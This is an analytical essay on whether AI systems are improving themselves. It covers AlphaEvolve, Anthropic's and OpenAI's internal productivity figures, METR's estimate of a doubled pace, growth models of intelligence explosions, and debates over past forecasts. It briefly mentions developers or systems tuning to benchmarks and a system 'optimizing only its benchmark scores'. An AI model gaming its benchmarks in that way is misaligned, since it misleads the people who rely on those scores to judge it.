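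A Gemini model had therefore made it faster to train Gemini models. The saving was only 1% of the training run because the kernel is a small part of it. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall implies that the kernel took about 5% of the run. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%, and any gain beyond that has to come from other parts of the system. AlphaEvolve has found some gains elsewhere, including a speed-up of as much as 32.5% in FlashAttention, another routine that language models use heavily.

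The effect on Gemini's abilities is smaller still. Ruan and colleagues found that models' abilities rise with the logarithm of training compute, so a 1% saving is worth about 1/230 of a tenfold increase. But if Google used the saving for more training, the model should get slightly better at most of what its data cover, including tasks that nobody was thinking about when AlphaEvolve found the faster kernel. That would be general self-improvement by the definition used here, though far too small to notice.

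People also did much of the work. Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that the team tries to "identify critical pieces that can be accelerated", so people chose the kernel. When the agent proposed a change to one of Google's chips, the chip's designers checked that it was correct. Harder problems may need more human help than a kernel, which can be scored by timing it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would steer it towards valid solutions.

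### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, covers a much larger share of the work. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts only production code that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders also count scripts and experimental code when they put the share at 90% or more. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other software automatically generates some of the rest.

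In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Together, the two figures support Anthropic's remark about tracing. If as much as 20% of the new total did not come from Claude, that remainder alone would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now spend their days directing Claude are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did then, so a large part of the remainder probably isn't hand-written.

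Neither figure measures progress in AI. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity and reports that its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. The share of merged lines also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to the imaginary Systems A and B, which practised writing fast training code. Each time the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

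Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speed-up as a real-world gain, because its size depends on how much waste the starting code contains. AlphaEvolve's gain was only 1% on Gemini's training code, from which Google's engineers had presumably already removed most of the waste. Results from different models can still be compared, because the task stayed the same. They show very fast improvement at one well-specified kind of task, but not whether that improvement transfers to other kinds.

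Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, the weak point of the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested. In one project, Claude-powered agents worked on an AI safety problem: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

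The other test used records of real research sessions. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. We would expect these results from a model that can often spot a mistake but seldom improves on good judgement. Because the judge was also Claude, it may have shared the mistakes of the models it was judging.

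In September, Anthropic published a broader index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the work people still lead is no harder to hand over than the work they have already handed over. This seems doubtful, since people presumably gave Claude the easiest work first.

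Critics have objected most to the staff surveys. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Anthropic accepts that the true figure was probably somewhat lower than four.

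METR (2026) made a related criticism in May of an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It concluded that the answers provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because its own research had shown that people estimate such gains badly. Tom's Hardware added that nobody had audited the figures in the June article, which appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. A company in that position has a reason to present its products as powerful, although a claim that AI may soon build itself could also alarm investors and regulators.

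### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI found that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of coding-agent effort for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a day. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These numbers measure effort, and an hour of an agent's effort may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says that the 3.1 figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents,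 not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI used another AI system to classify whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out sessions where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July, including on longer tasks. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Such an agent still saves a researcher a lot of time, but like an intern, it needs a supervisor who knows when the work has gone wrong.

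OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by research activity, using an Epoch AI scheme that ranges from deciding what to work on, through building and running things, to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August. Code was the largest in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown notably since then. High-level planning remained a very small share. This evidence has an advantage over the surveys because it comes from records of what people delegated to the agents.

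Researchers at OpenAI also ran more experiments each than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. OpenAI links the increase to the agents but notes that its computing supply grew a great deal over the same period. Researchers with more computing would run more experiments even without agents, so the count can't separate the two causes. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these individual measures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

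### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let an outside group, METR, try to separate these causes, and METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

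The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and records of computing, headcount and code. They also saw internal surveys and interviewed about fifteen key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

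| Estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The third row is a reason for caution, because at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration. METR considered two explanations for the fourth, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's choice of starting period could also matter, since it acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la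 IA* (2026).

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 20, AI would account for 8 of the 10 extra points. Without AI, the index would have risen by 12 points, so AI raised the pace by about two-thirds. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

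The usual rival explanation for the acceleration is computing power. The newsletter Forecasting AI Futures had raised it in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* when discussing Mythos Preview, whose score jumped well above the earlier trend. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new and larger class, so the jump might have been a one-off effect of spending more on training. METR says it is "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing no faster than before. The newsletter also worried that Anthropic may optimise for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its version of the index. If it did so more heavily after October 2025, part of the acceleration would not be real.

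The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. For example, if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and did not help with the other 45%, they would finish the whole job only about twice as fast.

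### The dispute over a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches the company's safety measures to the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Anthropic has discussed its own position in terms of whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that the company's public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two.

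METR also read the private version of that report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

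Anthropic's own estimates then rose within a few weeks. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released with the model in September and describes its tests and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 to the inclusion of models that Anthropic had not yet released, Infobae reports. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express. Outsiders who looked only at public models would therefore have missed part of the change.

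Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Whether it has may depend on the baseline for the doubling. METR's figure of two compares the present with an earlier period, whereas Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. On METR's central guesses, that second ratio is nearer 1.7 than 2. It would be somewhat higher if the earlier period had also benefited from AI, as it surely did to some extent. METR's headline figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement, but the uncertainties are too large to confirm it.

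Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been redacted and which of its conclusions depended on it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves to some extent. The staff told readers that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

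Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day the study appeared. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions by arguing that explaining "exactly what is driving the speedup" would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

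This is a reasonable argument about safety, and it is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR's study is still better evidence than the companies' own figures, because METR's staff had no financial stake in the answer and published a wide range of estimates. But accepting the figure of two means trusting METR's judgement about data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Which abilities improved

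If METR is right about the doubling, it matters which abilities improved. The index doesn't show this, just as the averages didn't distinguish Systems A and B. METR warned that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Negotiating a price, choosing a research problem and much ordinary office work are messy in this sense.

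The companies' internal measures cover a still narrower range: writing code, speeding it up, running experiments, fixing infrastructure and choosing the next step in an investigation. Rapid gains on all of these would be good evidence for the capacity Chalmers calls G, if G is skill at AI research, but no evidence about the other capacities that are supposed to rise with it. In its June article, Anthropic predicts that a system capable of automated AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science, but it offers no measurements of such a transfer. It also mentions that AI systems have learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles after failing at first. These abilities are far from coding, but Anthropic doesn't trace them to Claude's work on its successors.

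AlphaEvolve's later results are in fields that have little to do with training language models, but it achieved them the same way it improved the kernel, by improving a program against an automatic score. Signal and Syntax (2026), summarising a post by Google DeepMind, reports that software for finding variations in DNA made 30% fewer errors, and that a program found a workable way to run an electricity grid over 88% of the time, up from 14%. Pinker could accept all of these results and still call AlphaEvolve a gadget for writing better programs.

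The cause of Anthropic's acceleration would be more informative. If Claude helped its developers find a better method of learning, or a cheaper way to train on the same data, the next model should improve at nearly everything, including tasks that nobody chose. If Claude instead helped them build practice material for one subject after another, the gains would still be narrow but would arrive faster. METR had access to directly relevant data on the efficiency of algorithms and the use of training data, but Anthropic chose to keep the cause of the speed-up private.

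### How much of the work was the system's own

People still choose what to work on at every company described here. OpenAI states that its staff set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. METR learned from Anthropic that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR judged that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

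These reports describe no self-improvement if "self" means a single program, but a good deal of it if "self" means a line of models together with the company that builds them. Some of that improvement is recursive, because a model that is better at speeding up training code helps to produce a successor that is even better at it. METR thinks AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown over time. This is weak recursion by Hyperdimensional's standard, because people still do the planning.

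Anthropic argues that the need for people to choose research directions may limit progress less than it seems. It says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. Even if Claude never learned to choose research directions, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude, so each person would steer much more work than before. This is plausible for routine improvements, but less so for research like the two conference questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, where a poor choice of experiments made most of the later work useless. Anthropic also concedes that more computing and data might not produce the judgement that separates a competent researcher from a great one.

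METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It also said that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view.

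## How far experiments and computing power limit the process

METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic, but it looked only twelve months ahead. Pinker's point that science has to wait for experiments applies over any period, but waiting would only slow self-improvement unless the system ran out of the means to experiment. In AI research most experiments are training runs on computers, so the wait is largely for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models.

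### A growth model with one crucial number

Economists use a simple model to ask whether improvement will speed up. In this model, A is how much useful work a company's AI software gets out of a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so research effort doubles too. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A takes more research than the last. Economists measure how quickly ideas get harder to find with r, the number of times A doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles.

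The length of each doubling follows in four steps:

1. If r is 2, doubling the total research doubles A twice. More generally, to double A once, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of A therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Twice as many researchers are now doing it.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

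With r = 2, a doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first, because 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + … adds up to 1/(1 − 0.71). With r = 0.5, a doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
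|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 16 years | 12 months | 3 months |
| Ten doublings, about a thousandfold rise | 1,023 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | Never | Never | 3.4 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so this alone doesn't rule out an explosion. In the r = 0.5 column, recursive self-improvement happens without an explosion.

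These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that research effort rises in exact proportion to A, nothing else runs short, and r stays constant. The model also treats improvement as continuous, although real systems improve in rounds of designing, training and testing.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that when improvement comes in rounds, ability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the rounds keep getting shorter (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), but their total length still grows without limit. In practice, every training run takes some time. Suppose that in the r = 2 column no round can be shorter than three months. The acceleration then ends at the fifth doubling. From then on A doubles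 every three months, which makes it sixteen times as high each year, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

### Can more thinking replace more computing?

The assumption that research effort doubles along with A is especially doubtful. Extra AI researchers can think of more experiments, but they have to run them on the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is high, a company with many researchers and few chips can get by with smaller, better-chosen experiments. If it is zero, then once there are enough researchers to use all the chips, adding more doesn't speed up research.

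The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with labour and computing weighted equally, to show how much research effort rises if a company gets more researchers but no more chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 50 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 19 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 7.1 times | No limit |
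| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | Twice the effort |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

In the 0.5 row, even r = 2 doesn't produce an explosion. Once research effort stops rising, each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period researchers became much more expensive relative to computing. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing can probably replace researchers. When they measured computing in the ordinary way, they got an elasticity of 2.58. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, which get more expensive as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic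 model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two estimates have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion needs only r greater than 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would also require software improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. Under that condition, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

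Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates are unaffected. If it changed, both could be wrong, and they warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong. They describe their results as qualitatively similar under other assumptions, but when they priced computing differently, the 2.58 estimate fell to 0.89, below the dividing line.

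Even an elasticity of zero would only tie progress to the supply of chips, which is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also earns money that buys more chips, and can help with chip research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include these feedback loops in their model. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads fast enough, but how fast it will spread is disputed.

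Computing power could also limit progress because some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. According to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If AI researchers had a fixed stock of chips, they might therefore gain less from finding better algorithms than past trends suggest.

### How strong the loop is now

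Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by how many points better software adds. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. This way, they don't have to assume that research effort doubles whenever software does.

They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch's data that a tenfold improvement in efficiency is equivalent to about 15 points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would then have to make research about 15% more productive.

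Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the gains that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain and possibly zero. Staff later said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% a point, while reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

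Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. Suppose AI gave researchers no help over the first eight of those points and the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight. The recent gain would then be 19% a point, above the threshold. The value of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, once improvements after the initial training are included. That would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on the paper, called the calibration "very loose". They didn't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

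Naam is more sceptical and calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Most of the difference between these estimates could depend on how far one trusts the staff survey. If Anthropic's researchers had become 1.5 times as productive instead of four times, the loop would have to be about six times as strong by the same formula, which is within Naam's range.

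Naam has good reason to distrust surveys and benchmarks, because OpenAI's agents look less capable in its records of real research tasks. They succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. They could maintain an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to roughly 15 minutes, and this limit was no higher in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. But staff probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which could hide some progress. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks of about three hours. Naam expects AI systems to eventually improve themselves without human help, but he expects diminishing returns to prevent runaway improvement.

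The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion similar to Naam's by looking at spending. They find that AI progress has sped up but each further unit of progress costs more, and they infer from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since ideas also get harder to find when r is 2.

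### The comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that averages like these will miss a sudden change. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI reported a proof that settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel argues that models improve this fast wherever people can check the answers and let them practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is such a field, because much of it is trying things persistently and combining ideas from neighbouring areas. He expects each AI system to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person once these systems match the best human researchers, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop.

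The comparison is weakest on computing power. Checking a proof takes little of it, but testing a new way to train a large model may take thousands of chips for weeks. The effect of 50 times the work therefore depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine. With their higher estimate, research effort would rise 19-fold. With their lower one, it wouldn't rise at all until the company bought more chips. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also had trouble choosing which experiments to run, which is harder for a model to practise than proofs.

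Patel's argument does weaken any forecast based on recent averages. A measurement of how much AI helped mathematicians in 2023 would have been little help in predicting what happened by 2026. Similarly, a 9% gain per point over the past two years is weak evidence about the next two.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether such rapid growth could last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that their intelligence could then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

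- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- **One bottleneck is enough.** Even if nine-tenths of a program ran infinitely fast, the whole would be only ten times as fast.
- **Resources and physics impose limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.
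- **Ability grows more slowly than computing.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing brought only linear growth in ratings.

Thorstad adds that fast growth often ends. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026.

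Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers has too little evidence for the proportionality thesis about intelligence and design ability. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, arguing that his modest advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It also isn't clear that Turing's advantage as a designer was modest.

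The best reply to Thorstad starts from one of his own examples. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or about once every two years, while the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold. To keep up the pace, companies had to increase their research effort about 18-fold, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. That gives an r of about 5, far above the 1 that an explosion needs. Ideas got much harder to find, but if the faster chips had done the research and nothing else had held them back, progress would still have exploded. People did the research instead, and their number never grew fast enough for an explosion.

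The point about chess ratings also depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that ratings are logarithmic, so equal gains in rating multiply a player's odds of winning by the same factor. A program whose rating rises steadily can therefore also be described as improving exponentially. There is no agreed way to decide which description is right, for chess ratings or for most measures of AI ability.

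The reply shows that an explosion isn't ruled out just because ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that one will happen. Thorstad is still right to ask for evidence that growth will last, because nobody has shown that r stays above 1 while software improves a thousandfold. The bottlenecks he describes are also real. But the explosion he argues against is larger than the one defined here, which takes only a few rounds of improvement, each faster than the last. Such a process could level off long before the superintelligence he has in mind and still bring ten years' progress in one.

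### Speed and breadth

These estimates are much more relevant to whether self-improvement will explode than to whether it will be general, because r measures how fast software improves and not which abilities improve with it. Gains in training efficiency like AlphaEvolve's could make self-improvement general even at the slow pace of the r = 0.5 column, without an explosion.

Conversely, progress in AI research could take off while medicine and law improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues build a version of their model with two kinds of ability, one that helps to improve algorithms and one that matters for the rest of the economy, and only the first appears in the condition for acceleration. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but allow that it could spread, for example if a system optimizing only its benchmark scores found a way to learn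 from far fewer examples.

A shortage of chips doesn't support the heterogeneity objection, because it would slow every kind of training. A shortage of data could support it, because a hospital's scans don't teach a model to negotiate. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, self-improvement may have to proceed one field at a time, because each new field needs its own examples and experiments. In a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Ho and colleagues argue instead that most progress in algorithms lets a model learn more from the data it already has. In that case, a system that improved its own algorithms could get better at reading X-rays without any new X-rays to learn from.

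## Past predictions and proposed tests

An experiment could settle whether self-improvement has to proceed one field at a time, but so far the two sides have mostly argued by pointing to each other's failed forecasts.

### What Pinker doubted

In 2022, Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were collecting GPT-3's silly mistakes. In one example, the model had to say how many trophies were on a table after a person put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would avoid such mistakes. Pinker replied, in the essay Aaronson published, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model, an internal picture of how things work. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one.

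Alexander reports that GPT-4 could add up the trophies and that GPT-5 could solve harder problems. He also cites OpenAI's claim that an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but GPT-4's success with the trophies is enough to count against Pinker's doubt. People now use language models for email and legal drafting every day.

Alexander's other example is less damaging to Pinker. In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander counts this as another failed prediction, but Pinker was talking about the rate of improvement. Epoch's index has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, and whether that counts as exponential depends, as with chess ratings, on how much improvement a point represents.

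Pinker has admitted that he underestimated the models, but in September 2026 he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips. He had said in 2022 that even if larger models stopped blundering, this would not show that they were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), so his forecast about blunders was not a test of his view of general intelligence.

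In 2022 Marcus and Alexander bet on what AI would be able to do by 2030, so the bets can't be settled yet. Aaronson noted at the time that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric did. He expected it to be clear by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses. The answer on proofs seems to have come early. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, using an average of about three hours of heavy computing on each.

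### Predictions of a takeoff

Believers in rapid self-improvement have missed too. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues report in *why smart people make weak arguments* that Elon Musk said in early 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year. That November, a researcher at OpenAI claimed only that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, surpassed the best humans "in some domains". Zvi says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. Musk was wrong if he meant every domain, and if he meant something else, it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

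Other forecasts cannot be checked yet. Aschenbrenner wrote that predicting AGI by 2027 required only extrapolating straight lines on a graph. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, appeared in April 2025 and gave 2027 as the single most likely year. In November 2026 Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away, but acknowledged that the scenario's writers had somewhat later median dates. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year but will probably pass without the event, and the forecaster may have made no mistake. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, already considers forecasts of imminent AGI "widely off the mark".

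El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the broadest case against the believers' past predictions. He found that, sixty years after Good's paper, no AI system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, and that people had conceived every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. Annual spending on AI research grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

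Some of his evidence was weak when he wrote it. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. He also wrote that every experiment had levelled off after one or two cycles, but the Darwin Gödel Machine, published six months earlier, had kept improving for much longer. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came later. His main claim has held up better, because people still choose the goals and direction of research at every company that has published its record.

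In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says he thinks the forecast that AI would improve very fast was clearly right, but he sees little sign that it is transforming the world, as was also forecast. Having correctly predicted fast improvement is not by itself a reason to trust someone's view on whether AI will take over its own improvement.

### Why a wrong forecast leaves the argument standing

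A forecast depends on more premises than an argument about what is possible, so the forecast can fail without refuting the argument. Pinker doubted larger models because he believed they had no world model and would therefore keep making the same mistakes. The models' success is evidence against that belief, but not against his separate claim that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Similarly, Good's argument is not refuted by his having predicted the wrong date.

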